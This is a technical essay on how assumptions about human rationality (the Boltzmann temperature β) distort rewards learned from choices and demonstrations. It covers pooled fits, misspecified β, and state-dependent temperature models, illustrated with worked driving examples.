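In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) used this effect to decide which teacher to ask. Their 21 simulated teachers, with β from 0 to 4, compared pairs of restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly. The learner knew each teacher's β and, for every question, chose the teacher whose answer it expected to improve its estimate most. Over 100 questions, this worked better than always asking the most consistent teacher.

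The learner began with high-β teachers and moved to lower ones as its estimates improved. It first had to learn which features were good and which were bad, and consistent teachers show this quickly. Later it had to learn how much each feature mattered, which it could do better from teachers' mistakes. So a consistent person may be the best source early on, and a less consistent one more informative later. The simulation gave all the teachers the same tastes and doesn't show how the method would perform if the learner also had to estimate each β.

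The benefit of mistakes depends on knowing β, because an observer can infer only the product of β and the gap from choices alone. An observer who uses the wrong β will estimate the gap precisely but incorrectly.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also treats pull and information as separate quantities. Its algorithm estimates a β for each online worker from pairwise comparisons, and at each round it solves linear equations for the items' rewards. On one side of the equations, each comparison is multiplied by β/2, with a plus sign for the winner and a minus sign for the loser. On the other side, it is multiplied by β² times a factor that shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable, much as p(1 − p) does.

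Shejole and colleagues allow β to be as low as −1, which describes a worker who tends to pick the worse item. This worker's choices move the reward estimate in the opposite direction from those of a worker with β = 1. But β² is the same for both, so the answers are just as informative once the algorithm has the right β.

How much a choice reveals about the reward also depends on the number of options. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compared full demonstrations with choices between two trajectories, using the same β for both. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high and less informative when it was low. A demonstrator can take many paths, and a very inconsistent demonstrator is likely to take one that reveals little about the reward, while a well-chosen comparison excludes such paths.

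### What the pooled fit estimates

Now suppose that the analyst has a very large number of choices, half from A and half from B, but does not know who made which. The analyst knows that the value gap is 1 and fits one β. The best fit reproduces the overall rate at which the two drivers take the better road, which is the average of 98.2% and 62.2%, or 80.2%. The β that gives this rate is

log(0.802 / 0.198) = 1.40

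The pooled estimate of 1.40 is lower than the mean of the two values, 2.25, because success rates flatten out as β grows. Raising β from 2.25 to 4 adds about 8 percentage points to the success rate, while lowering it from 2.25 to 0.5 subtracts 28. The pooled estimate fits neither driver, since a person with β = 1.40 makes 11 times as many mistakes as A and about half as many as B. More data would not help, because the estimate has already converged.

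The pooled β also changes with the value gap, from 2.18 at a gap of 0.2 to 0.77 at a gap of 3, even though A and B stay the same. When the gap is tiny, both drivers' success rates rise almost in a straight line with β, so the pooled value is close to the mean. When the gap is large, B makes nearly all the mistakes, and the pooled value falls towards 0.5. Fitting both kinds of decision would require two values of β, so using only one also distorts the relative sizes of the learned rewards.

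More often, the analyst fixes β and estimates the gap. In the first example, the estimated gap is 1.40 with β = 1, 0.35 with β = 4, and 2.80 with β = 0.5. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in terms of temperature: the higher the assumed temperature, the larger the differences in reward needed to explain the behaviour.

Companies also average over people when they train language models on human judgements. Annotators typically compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) averages the annotators' choice probabilities for each pair into a pooled win probability, and fits one reward to the pooled probabilities. In that analysis, the annotators differ in taste but have the same temperature. But the 80.2% for A and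 B is the same kind of average, and we can't tell from the average alone whether people differ in taste or in consistency.

For whole trajectories, Beliaev and Pedarsani show that the policy from a pooled fit earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward, provided that everyone supplies the same number of trajectories. This follows from feature matching and applies to a learner that samples its actions from the fitted policy. A learner that instead always chooses the best action under the learned reward would take the better road every time in the two-road example, because the estimated reward gap between the roads has the right sign, even though its size is wrong.

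A pooled fit also responds too much to some mistakes and too little to others. Suppose A and B make 100 choices each. The table compares the gap estimated with each driver's correct β to the gap estimated with β = 1 for both.

| Times each driver took the better road | Gap with the correct βs | Gap with β = 1 for both |
|---|---|---|
| A 98, B 62 | 0.97 | 1.39 |
| A 98, B 50 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| A 94, B 62 | 0.71 | 1.27 |

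The two columns are on different scales, so I compare percentage changes within each column. Twelve extra mistakes by B lower the correct estimate by 13% and the pooled one by 25%. Four extra mistakes by A lower the correct estimate by 27% but the pooled one by only 9%, because the pooled fit gives every mistake the same weight, whoever makes it.

One remedy is to keep β the same for everyone and multiply each person's contribution to the log-likelihood by a reliability score. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes this for annotators, with scores based on whether they give the same answer at different times and under different framings. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead gives each comparison a weight that depends on how strongly its more reliable annotators agree.

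An outside weight of this kind sets only the multiplier on each mismatch, whereas β, inside the softmax, also sets the predicted choice probability. With weights of 4 for A and 0.5 for B, the pull of equal mismatches has the correct ratio of 8 to 1, but the model still has one choice probability for both drivers. The weighted fit predicts that each will take the better road 94.2% of the time, which is a little low for A and much too high for B.

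An analyst who has to assume one β is usually safer choosing a value that is too low than one that is too high. Ghosal and colleagues used simulated people in small grid worlds to compare inference under an assumed β of 1 with inference under the true value. The assumption did considerable harm when people were less consistent than it implied, but much less when they were more consistent. If the analyst assumes β = 4 for B, each of B's mistakes has a weight of 3.93 instead of 0.31 at the true gap, so an ordinary slip counts as strong evidence about the reward.

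This asymmetry is consistent with the earlier result that a constant β can be absorbed into the scale of the reward, because Ghosal and colleagues had the learner choose among 1,000 possible rewards, which limited how far it could rescale them. They also ran a study with seven people, in which slippery controls made demonstrations difficult to give. Estimating β from tasks with known rewards improved what the learner inferred from these demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

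### Weights from the amount of data

Even when β is the same for everyone, demonstrations do not all count equally. The standard log-likelihood, as in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), is a plain sum over demonstrations. A driver who records 1,000 trips therefore has ten times the weight of one who records 100. If βs differ and the model includes them, person i's pull becomes

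Mᵢ βᵢ (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)

where Mᵢ is the number of demonstrations. Beliaev and Pedarsani's formula has no Mᵢ, which makes no difference to the balance between people when everyone supplies the same number. Otherwise, leaving it out gives a person with one trip as much weight as a person with a thousand.

Weighting by Mᵢ is appropriate in a model with the correct βs, because a longer record is better evidence. In a pooled fit, the same weighting makes the result depend on how much data each person supplied. If B makes eight times as many choices as A, the pooled β for a gap of 1 falls from 1.40 to 0.67. If A makes eight times as many as B, it rises to 2.79. Two companies could record the same two drivers and reach very different conclusions just because the drivers' shares of the shifts differed.

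Longer trajectories also count for more, since they contain more decisions. Vuorio and colleagues make this explicit in a method that updates the reward from one randomly chosen decision at a time. They multiply the mismatch at that decision by the number of demonstrations and the length of its trajectory to estimate the mismatch over the whole dataset. Weighting by length can favour inconsistent people. For example, a driver who keeps missing turnings makes extra decisions on each trip to get back on course, and so counts for more.

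The details of the method can change this balance. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) allow demonstrations of different lengths and discount the features of later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step 100 places after the first has 37% of the first step's weight. They also warn that one sampling method for estimating the gradient may favour shorter demonstrations. An analyst could divide each trajectory's contribution by its length, but then a decision on a 10-step trip would count ten times as much as one on a 100-step trip.

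The remaining weight comes from how often people visit each state. In Snoswell and colleagues' gradient, the predicted part adds up the features of every state, weighted by the probability of being there at each step. The observed part does the same with actual visits. If drivers pass a busy junction on 1,000 trips and a quiet one on 10, the data include a hundred times as many choices at the busy junction. The fit can then describe the quiet junction badly without lowering the likelihood much.

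How often a driver reaches a junction also depends on how consistent the driver is. Suppose A and B start the same number of trips at one junction, and each road from it leads to another junction. At every junction, the better road is worth 1 more than the worse road to both drivers. A takes the worse road from the first junction on 1.8% of trips and B on 37.8%, so B makes about 95% of the choices at the junction on that road. Fitting a single β to both drivers' choices there gives 0.57. At the junction on the better road, where A makes 61% of the choices, the same method gives 1.68. An analyst who let β vary by state but not by person would conclude that drivers become less consistent after a wrong turn, although neither driver's β has changed.

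## How one temperature for easy and hard decisions distorts the learned reward

A single temperature gives drivers' mistakes the wrong weights when β differs between drivers. It can also rank the features of the reward in the wrong order when β differs between decisions, even if all the drivers are identical.

Suppose avoiding a toll is worth 1 to drivers and avoiding a traffic jam is worth 1.5. They can avoid the toll at well-signed forks, where the choice is easy and β is 2, and the jam at complicated interchanges, where they have a few seconds to pick a lane and β is 0.5. Under the softmax, they make the better choice 88% of the time at the forks and 68% of the time at the interchanges.

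The analyst sees only the choices and assumes one β for both places. Since the choices determine only the product of β and the value gap, the estimates are

estimated worth = true worth × true β / assumed β

| | Avoiding the toll | Avoiding the jam |
|---|---|---|
| True worth | 1 | 1.5 |
| Estimate with β = 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Estimate with β = 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Estimate with β = 2 | 1 | 0.375 |

Assuming β = 2 gives the correct value for the toll and assuming β = 0.5 gives the correct value for the jam, but using any one β for both makes the toll look 2.7 times as important as the jam. A success rate of 68% could mean that drivers care little about the jam, or that the correct lane is hard to pick. A model with one temperature allows only the first explanation, so it counts mistakes caused by difficulty as evidence that drivers care little.

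The order reverses whenever the ratio of the two βs exceeds the ratio of the two worths. Here the βs differ by a factor of 4 and the worths by a factor of 1.5. A factor of 4 is not extreme, since the two lottery choices that Enke and Shubatt picked as illustrations would need βs that differ by a factor of about 7.

Suppose a navigation system plans with the learned reward and must choose between a toll road and a jammed free road. It takes the free road every time and loses 0.5. The drivers facing the same choice would take the toll road more than half the time at any positive β. So the system does worse than the people it learned from, although it makes no random errors.

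Collecting more data makes the analyst more confident in the wrong ranking. With β = 1 and 100 choices of each kind, the toll's estimated lead is 1.25, with a standard error of about 0.38. Checking the model's predictions doesn't reveal the error, because the model reproduces the 88% and the 68% exactly.

Suppose the data also include choices between the toll and the jam, which are as common as the other two kinds and have a β of 1, so that drivers avoid the jam 62% of the time. One temperature can no longer fit all three rates, which exposes the problem. The best fit values the toll at 1.23 and the jam at 1.30, which is the right order but far from the true ratio. It also predicts 77% correct choices for the easy decisions at the forks, which is too low, and 79% for the hard ones at the interchanges, which is too high. Enke and Shubatt found errors of this kind when they fitted one β to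 lottery choices.

### When one temperature does no harm

Fitting a single temperature can still recover the relative weights if β varies only between people. Suppose everyone faces the same mix of one-step choices between two options. The probability of choosing an option, averaged over people, then depends only on its total value advantage. The single-temperature model correctly assumes this, but it gets the shape of the curve wrong because an average of different softmax curves is not itself a softmax curve.

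In 1989 Li and Duan showed, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, that a fit of this kind can still converge to the true weights multiplied by a constant. Two of their conditions are technical: the quantity being minimised must be convex, and its expected value must have a proper minimum. Fitting a softmax by maximum likelihood normally meets both. The demanding condition is that, across all decisions in which one option is better by a given total value, the average difference in each feature must be a linear function of that total. Feature differences satisfy this if their joint distribution is normal or, more generally, elliptically symmetric.

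Their result did not show whether the constant is positive. If it were zero, every feature would appear irrelevant, and if it were negative, the fit would turn likes into dislikes. *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (Chang, Park and Yan, 2025) proves that the constant is positive for two-option choices, under the same linearity condition and some standard assumptions.

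For example, suppose drivers A and B from the previous section, with βs of 4 and 0.5, make equally many choices and both value two features at 1 and 1.5. Suppose also that the differences in each feature are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. A fit with β fixed at 1 multiplies both weights by about 1.0, less than half the drivers' mean β of 2.25. The fitted weights are therefore smaller than the mean β would imply, but their ratio is still 1.5.

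If the features break the linearity condition, the fit can distort the ratio between their values. Suppose one feature is worth 0.2 and the other 3, and each decision involves only one of them. The pooled fit then gives 0.44 and 2.30, so the second feature appears about 5 times as valuable as the first instead of 15 times. The fit still ranks the features correctly because the average success rate rises with the value gap. Chang and colleagues note that an analyst can sometimes repair the distribution by reweighting the decisions.

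Their proof also allows the noise to vary between decisions, as long as it depends on the features only through the total value advantage. The result would still hold, for example, if people concentrated harder whenever more was at stake overall. In the opening example, β depends on whether the toll or the jam is at stake, which breaks this condition, so the weights absorb the difference in β.

These results cover single choices. On a longer trip, even purely personal variation can become tied to the decision. In the previous section's example, a single β came to 0.57 at the junction after a wrong turn, where B made most of the choices, and to 1.68 at the junction after the right turn. If each junction involved a different feature and the two features were equally valuable, using one temperature would make the feature after the right turn look about three times as valuable as the one after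 the wrong turn. The assumption that everyone faces similar decisions is therefore a strong one for recorded driving, where people's earlier mistakes affect which decisions they face. It is more realistic for a survey in which everyone answers the same questions.

### Why unequal noise is worse for choices than for measurements

Unequal noise alone does not bias the estimated weights in a linear regression. Suppose the drivers stated in dollars how much better one road was than the other, instead of choosing between them. Their answers about the interchanges would be more scattered than their answers about the forks, but if the errors averaged out, the mean answers would still give the true values. The analyst would need more answers for the same precision and would have to correct the standard errors.

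A choice shows only which option came out ahead, and doubling the noise has the same effect on how often the better option is chosen as halving the gap in reward between the options. This is true of logit models, which are the two-option softmax, and of probit models, which use a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Keele and Park's *Difficult Choices* (2006) contrasts these models with linear regression on this point, and cites Yatchew and Griliches's *Specification Error in Probit Models* (1985) for the result that unequal noise biases the estimated weights in such models.

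This doesn't contradict Li and Duan, because under their conditions the bias changes the size of the weights but not their ratios. Correct ratios may be good enough for an economist who wants to know which of two features matters more. If the noise depends on which feature is at stake, the bias affects the ratios too.

### Experiments with the wrong β

Ghosal and colleagues measured the harm from a wrong β in a grid of 100 coloured squares, where each of four colours had its own reward. The learner received five pieces of feedback from a simulated person, then planned with the average of the rewards that remained possible. They scored the learner by regret, scaled so that 0 means it planned as well as it would have with the true reward and 1 means it did no better than moving at random.

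The earlier finding that too low a β does little harm is based on regret. Regret stayed low, but the learned reward values were further from the true ones than with the correct β. A learner can therefore plan well on the grid it was trained on while being wrong about how much the colours are worth, and those errors could matter on a new grid with different trade-offs.

Fitting β also helped when the simulated people had systematic biases. In one test, people were short-sighted and also gave too much weight to the most intense moments of a path. The learner's regret was 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.11 with a β fitted to tasks whose rewards it knew. Regret was 0.05 with an exact model of both biases, but the standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two figures are indistinguishable. When people were short-sighted, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the learner closer to the version with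 a fitted β, while raising β to 5 made the learner worse. Fitting β did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

The researchers' seven-person study comes closest to the toll and the jam, because it included an easy and a hard kind of feedback. For each of five known rewards, participants gave five demonstrations and compared five pairs of paths. The demonstrations ran at six steps per second with slippery controls, while the comparisons had no time limit. The researchers used four of the rewards to fit a β for each kind of feedback, then tested the learner on the fifth.

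The benefit of fitting β to demonstrations was statistically significant (p = 0.02), while fitting it to comparisons alone made no clear difference (p = 0.34). The evidence for a benefit was strongest when the learner could request either kind of feedback (p = 0.0001). In that condition, the β = 1 learner treated hurried demonstrations and unhurried comparisons as equally reliable. However, the fitted βs also changed which kind of feedback the learner requested, so part of the benefit came from requesting more useful feedback, not only from interpreting it better.

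Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) also found it safer to assume too little consistency than too much. Their paper, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduces a method that estimates a probability distribution over action values and derives the reward from it. To test the method's sensitivity to β, they chose four values that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal in grid worlds. They trained the method on every combination of true and assumed β, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They then measured the difference between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the best action.

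With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. With more data, matching the true β mattered more, but a slight underestimate still appeared safer than an overestimate. This test, in supplementary material that may not have been peer reviewed, measures how well the learner predicts actions, not whether the learned reward has the right proportions. Each simulated demonstrator kept one β across all states, so the experiment can't show what happens when the learner assumes one β for easy and hard decisions whose true values differ.

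### Why overestimating β does more harm

Rescaling the reward can compensate for an error in a constant β, so the asymmetry arises only when something limits the reward's scale or when data are scarce.

Ghosal and colleagues limited the scale by considering only rewards whose squared weights add up to 1. Suppose two features have true weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and each is at stake in half of a very large number of two-option choices. The table gives the maximum likelihood weights under the same limit when the assumed β is ten times too high and when it is ten times too low.

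| True β | Assumed β | Success rates | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% and 57% | 0.996 and 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 98% and 95% | 0.73 and 0.68 |

In the first row, the person is right only slightly more often than chance. With β = 5, matching those rates would require weights of 0.08 and 0.06, but the limit rules out a reward that small. The best remaining fit puts nearly all the weight on one feature, so that at least the choices about the other look close to random, as they are in the data. The learned reward therefore gives almost no weight to a feature that is three-quarters as important as the first.

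The second row has the opposite problem. With β = 0.5, the learner would need weights of 8 and 6 to match the success rates. These exceed the limit, so it makes both weights as large as the limit allows. It understates the difference between them, but gets their order right and ignores neither.

With little data, the main problem is overconfidence. Suppose a person with β = 0.5 chooses five times between two options whose values differ by 1. About 28% of the time, at least three of the five choices will be mistakes. Suppose exactly three are mistakes, and the learner compares the true reward with one that swaps the two options' values. If the learner assumes β = 0.5, the odds in favour of the swapped reward are only 1.6 to 1, and a few more choices could overturn them. If it assumes β = 5, the odds are 148 to 1.

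Ghosal and colleagues prove in general that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Correct choices support the right ranking of options whatever the assumed β, so assuming a low β does little harm when people are reliable. Ghosal and colleagues also claim that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate at any β. This is too strong, because a reward with a wider gap between the best option and the others makes the correct choice even more probable.

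Assuming a lower β doesn't correct the order of the toll and jam estimates, because it multiplies both by the same factor. Only changing the ratio between the βs for the two kinds of decision can do that.

### The case for one temperature

Choices alone may not be enough to estimate separate temperatures, so the analyst often needs extra information, such as calibration tasks with known rewards. Errors in the estimated temperatures carry over into the learned reward.

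Suppose that β is 1 for both easy and hard decisions, and that the analyst checks this with 20 calibration choices of each kind, all with a value gap of 1. People will be right about 73% of the time, but by chance they could easily get 16 of the easy choices and 13 of the hard ones right. The analyst would then estimate βs of 1.39 and 0.62, and would more than double the value of what was at stake in the hard decisions relative to the easy ones, whereas a single temperature would have given the correct ratio.

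Keele and Park found a similar problem in simulations of probit models with variable noise. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 choices, and two variables determined the noise. The model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true values only 82% to 86% of the time, even when the model had exactly the right form, compared with 92% to 95% for ordinary probit models on data with equal noise. The variable-noise model's standard errors were also too small, which would lead an analyst to report effects that weren't there. The results were worse when the analyst left out a relevant variable or used an imperfect substitute, and Keele and Park conclude that the estimates tend to be biased in all but ideal conditions. The intervals were much more reliable when the data recorded answers on a four-point scale, so asking people how strongly they prefer an option may make variable noise easier to estimate.

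With a single temperature, the analyst also doesn't need to know who gave each demonstration or which decisions were hard. For one-step choices where everyone faces the same decisions and rationality varies only by person, a single temperature may distort only the scale of the reward.

Which model is better depends on how much the βs differ and how precisely the analyst can estimate them. If β is 20% lower for hard decisions than for easy ones, a single temperature distorts the relative worths by 25%, far less than the error from estimating the βs with 20 calibration choices of each kind. For the toll and the jam, the βs differ by a factor of 4, so even a rough calibration is useful. With 20 choices of each kind and a known gap of 1 in worth between the options, drivers would typically get about 18 of the easy choices and 12 of the hard ones right. The estimated βs would then be 2.2 and 0.41,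 and the corrected worths 0.91 for the toll and 1.85 for the jam. The ratio would be 2.0 instead of 1.5, but the navigation system would still take the toll road.

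## What a state-dependent temperature can mean

A model can value the toll and the jam correctly only if its β changes with the state. Three models fit that description. In one, β(s) multiplies the reward of state s. In another, a temperature μ(s) replaces the constant μ in the soft Bellman equation. In the third, β(s) affects only the choice made in state s, and the driver values each option as if all later choices would be perfect.

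The last two are identical for a single choice between options of known value, so the lottery and game studies can't distinguish them. They differ when one decision leads to another. Suppose a driver picks between two roads, one leading to a quiet junction and the other to a busy one. Each junction has a good exit worth 2 and a bad exit worth 0, and nothing else on the trip has any value. β is 1 everywhere except at the busy junction, where it is 1/3, so μ is 3 there. Later rewards aren't discounted.

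| Model | Takes the road to the quiet junction | Takes the good exit at the quiet junction | Takes the good exit at the busy junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| β(s) multiplies the reward | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| μ(s) in the soft Bellman equation | 25% | 88% | 66% |
| The same, with a KL cost instead of an entropy bonus | 57% | 88% | 66% |
| β(s) at the moment of choice only | 50% | 88% | 66% |

### β(s) as a multiplier on the reward

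Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, starts from the maximum entropy distribution over paths and replaces the constant β with a function of the state:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) r(s))

The sum runs over the states on the path. Lerner wants robots that work alongside people to predict more mistakes in states people find difficult or unfamiliar.

The formula doesn't produce those mistakes where they should occur. Suppose that each move has a certain outcome and that the driver has reached the busy junction, b. Every path still open to the driver includes b, so the probability of every path contains the factor exp(β(b) r(b)). This factor cancels when we compare two exits, and the choice between them depends only on β at the states that follow. The driver in the table therefore takes the good exit 88% of the time at the busy junction, whatever β(b) is. (If a path can return to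 b, then β(b) does affect the choice, but only by changing how much the driver gains or loses by coming back.)

β(s) really rescales the reward. A driver with reward r(s) and multiplier β(s) behaves exactly like one with reward β(s) r(s) and a constant β of 1. That can change which states the driver prefers. Suppose a clear road has a reward of −2 and a jammed road has a reward of −3. With β = 1 on both, the driver takes the clear road 73% of the time. Now suppose an analyst believes that people drive erratically in jams, and sets β to 0.5 on the jammed road. The jam then counts as −1.5, and the driver takes the jammed road 62% of the time.

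The result also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If we add 4 to both rewards, the clear road is worth 2 and the jammed road 1. The difference between them hasn't changed, so a constant β would give the same choices as before. But with β = 0.5 on the jammed road, the driver now takes the clear road 82% of the time. Lowering β in a state makes the driver more likely to choose that state if its reward is negative, and less likely if its reward is positive.

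If the reward depends on the action as well as the state, β(s) no longer cancels, but it multiplies only the immediate reward, not later rewards. Suppose a turn costs 1 in tolls at the junction and saves 3 later. With β = 1, the driver takes it 88% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 at the junction makes the driver take the better option more often, 95% of the time, because it shrinks the toll to 0.1 and leaves the later saving at 3.

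Lerner argues that the new parameters give a more natural parametrisation, which may be easier to fit and interpret, while acknowledging that a suitable cost function could already produce any distribution over paths. Both the multiplier and the reward are weighted sums of the same state features. Swapping the two sets of weights leaves every path's probability unchanged, so one person's demonstrations can't show which set belongs to the reward. Lerner therefore assumes several people who share a reward but have different multipliers.

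There is very little evidence for the model. Lerner planned to test it on recordings of 88 people playing *Overcooked*, a cooking video game, but did not run the experiments. The paper reports only a toy test in a grid world, where the method recovered the weights of simulated agents. Lerner says this worked "pretty well" and notes that nobody had compiled rigorous results. Even a rigorous version of this test would not show that the model describes people, because the simulated agents were built to follow it exactly.

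### μ(s) in the soft Bellman equation

Bui and colleagues put the variation into the entropy term. Their agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

r(s, a) − μ(s) log π(a | s)

They prove that the best policy has the familiar softmax form, with μ(s) in place of μ:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = μ(s) log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/μ(s))

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/μ(s))

As with a single temperature, exactly one V satisfies these equations when γ is below 1. Bui and colleagues give the example of taxi drivers looking for customers, who might be more or less rational in different parts of a city, depending on the profits available there or on how dense the roads are.

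A higher μ(s) makes the choice in s more random, which is the effect missing from Lerner's model. The driver in the table takes the good exit 66% of the time at the busy junction and 88% at the quiet one. The temperature at a later junction also affects V(s′), and therefore the value of every action that leads there, so the agent takes its own later randomness into account when it plans.

However, a higher temperature μ raises a state's value even when its options are worth nothing. Suppose both options in a state are worth 0. The state's value is then μ log 2, which is 0.69 at μ = 1 and 2.08 at μ = 3, and all of it comes from the entropy bonus. An agent choosing between two such states, with a temperature of 1 at the moment of choice, picks the more erratic state (μ = 3) 80% of the time. If the alternative were a certain reward of 1.5, it would still pick the erratic state 64% of the time.

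This happens for any set of options, because a small increase in μ(s) raises V(s) by the size of the increase times the entropy of the choice in s, and entropy is never negative. So the agent never avoids a state because it expects to make mistakes there. In the table, it heads for the busy junction 75% of the time, even though it will do worse there.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the bonus can distort the learned reward. Suppose real drivers take the two roads equally often, and the analyst uses the correct μ at each junction. The model can match their behaviour only if the reward at the busy junction is 1.12 lower than at the quiet one. The analyst would conclude that drivers dislike busy junctions, but the penalty only offsets the bonus.

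### When the bonus is real

Economists who study route choice use the same recursion to model a different kind of driver. In *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025), the value of moving from state s to state s′ includes a random term multiplied by μ(s). In models of this family, the driver sees the random terms on arriving at a junction, but the analyst never does. A random term might represent a delivery van blocking a lane that day.

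For this traveller, the bonus is a real benefit. Two exits that are each worth 0 on average are together worth more than 0, because the traveller can see which one is better today and take it. The more the exits vary from day to day, the more this flexibility is worth. Taking the exit that is worse on average is then not a mistake, and a high μ(s) means that the analyst lacks information, not that the traveller is careless. The choice probabilities at the junction are the same under both interpretations, but an analyst who thinks a high μ(s) reflects error has good reason to remove the bonus.

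### Measuring randomness from uniform choice

The fix is to charge the agent for departing from random choice, instead of rewarding it for randomness. With n options in state s, the agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards minus

μ(s) KL(π ‖ uniform)

where the uniform policy gives every option a probability of 1/n. The state's value becomes

V(s) = μ(s) log [(1/n) Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/μ(s))]

The only change is the factor 1/n, which subtracts μ(s) log n from the state value. A state with two options worth 0 now has value 0 at every temperature.

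Bui and colleagues prove a closely related result. Their entropy objective is equivalent to a KL-cost objective in which the agent receives an extra reward of μ(s) log n on every visit to s. If μ is constant, every state has the same number of actions and the process never ends, these extra rewards add up to a constant and don't change the agent's behavior. If μ varies, the agent can collect more extra reward by visiting states with a high μ.

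Even with a constant μ, the extra reward matters if junctions have different numbers of exits. Knies, Lorca and Melo (2021), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, point out that standard models of this kind make travellers "choice-loving", because another exit always raises a junction's value. Their own model subtracts a penalty of κ log n at each junction with n exits and fixes μ at 1. When κ is 1, this is the same as measuring randomness relative to uniform choice.

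In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road, the maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. With κ = 1, the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. Knies and colleagues consider this split more sensible, and they report that GPS data from a real road network support the penalty.

With the KL cost, a higher temperature lowers a junction's value. As μ(s) rises from 0 to infinity, V(s) falls from the value of the best option to the plain average of all options. In the example, the busy junction has a value of 1.16 and the quiet one 1.43, so the driver chooses the quiet one 57% of the time.

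This gap of 0.27 is smaller than the 0.44 difference in the average reward the driver will collect, which is 1.76 at the quiet junction and 1.32 at the busy one. The remaining 0.17 comes from the KL cost, which is 0.33 at the quiet junction and 0.16 at the busy one, where the driver deliberates less. A driver who foresaw the mistakes but had no deliberation cost would choose the quiet junction 61% of the time, as in the self-consistent model that Cundy and Filan describe.

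*Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) develops this version for decision trees, with a separate β at every node. It also allows reference distributions other than the uniform one, so a driver's default could be to go straight on. One recursion then covers several kinds of node. When β is very large, a node's value is that of its best option, as for a perfect player. When β is 0, the value is the average, as for a roll of the dice. When β is very large and negative, the value is that of the worst option, as for an opponent's move.

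β can be interpreted as effort, measured by how many random samples a person draws before taking the best one found. A person who draws more samples at a node would then choose more consistently there. But the proof offered for this interpretation shows only that sampling and the softmax become alike as β grows, when both almost always find the best option. It gives little support for the interpretation at low values of β, where people make most of their mistakes.

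### β(s) only at the moment of choice

The third model keeps the driver's randomness out of the planning altogether. The analyst first computes the ordinary optimal values,

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max_b Q*(s′, b)]

and then applies the softmax in each state with that state's own β:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β(s) Q*(s, a))

When β is constant, Skalse and colleagues call this model Boltzmann-rational. Lowering β(s) makes the choice in s noisier and does not affect choices in other states. The driver in the table often takes the wrong exit at the busy junction, but is equally likely to take either road at the start, because both junctions are worth 2 to a driver who always chooses the best exit.

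Applying β(s) to the optimal values Q* gives the easiest model to interpret. Q* has to be computed only once for each candidate reward, however many versions of β(s) the analyst tries. In the soft Bellman version, changing the temperature at one state changes the values of all the states that lead to it. Models that mix the optimal policy with random action also use Q*. However, the maximum used to compute Q* has a kink wherever two options tie, which makes fitting by gradient methods harder than with the soft values, which change smoothly with the reward.

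The driver in this model never anticipates a mistake. Real drivers may take a longer route to avoid an interchange where they often end up in the wrong lane. The third model can attribute such a detour only to chance or to a dislike of the interchange, so it will tend to learn a penalty that isn't part of the true reward. The KL version can attribute at least some of the detour to the higher temperature at the interchange. The entropy version makes the problem worse because it predicts that drivers will seek out the interchange.

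Similarly, Anderson and colleagues counted chess blunders against perfect play, which fits the third model. A player who gives up a difficult win for an easy draw has blundered by that standard, but may have judged correctly that the win was too hard to carry out.

### Why the linear equation is lost

Todorov's control problems have a linear Bellman equation when the control cost has the same weight in every state. To see what a state-dependent temperature does, let a unit of KL divergence cost μ(s) in state s. The cost of being in s is then

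q(s) + μ(s) KL(u ‖ p)

where q(s) is the state cost, p the passive dynamics and u the probabilities that the agent imposes. This is the KL version of the soft Bellman model, with costs in place of rewards and the passive dynamics in place of uniform choice. The lowest expected total cost v(s) satisfies

v(s) = q(s) − μ(s) log Σ p(s′ | s) exp(−v(s′)/μ(s))

Now let z(s) = exp(−v(s)/μ(s)), as in the case with one μ. Dividing the equation by −μ(s) and exponentiating gives

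z(s) = exp(−q(s)/μ(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) exp(−v(s′)/μ(s))

The last factor divides v(s′) by the temperature of s, but z(s′) divides it by the temperature of s′. To write the factor in terms of z(s′), we need a power:

exp(−v(s′)/μ(s)) = z(s′)^(μ(s′)/μ(s))

The equation for z is therefore

z(s) = exp(−q(s)/μ(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′)^(μ(s′)/μ(s))

It is linear only if every exponent is 1, which requires μ to be the same on both sides of every possible move. If all the states are connected, μ must then be constant.

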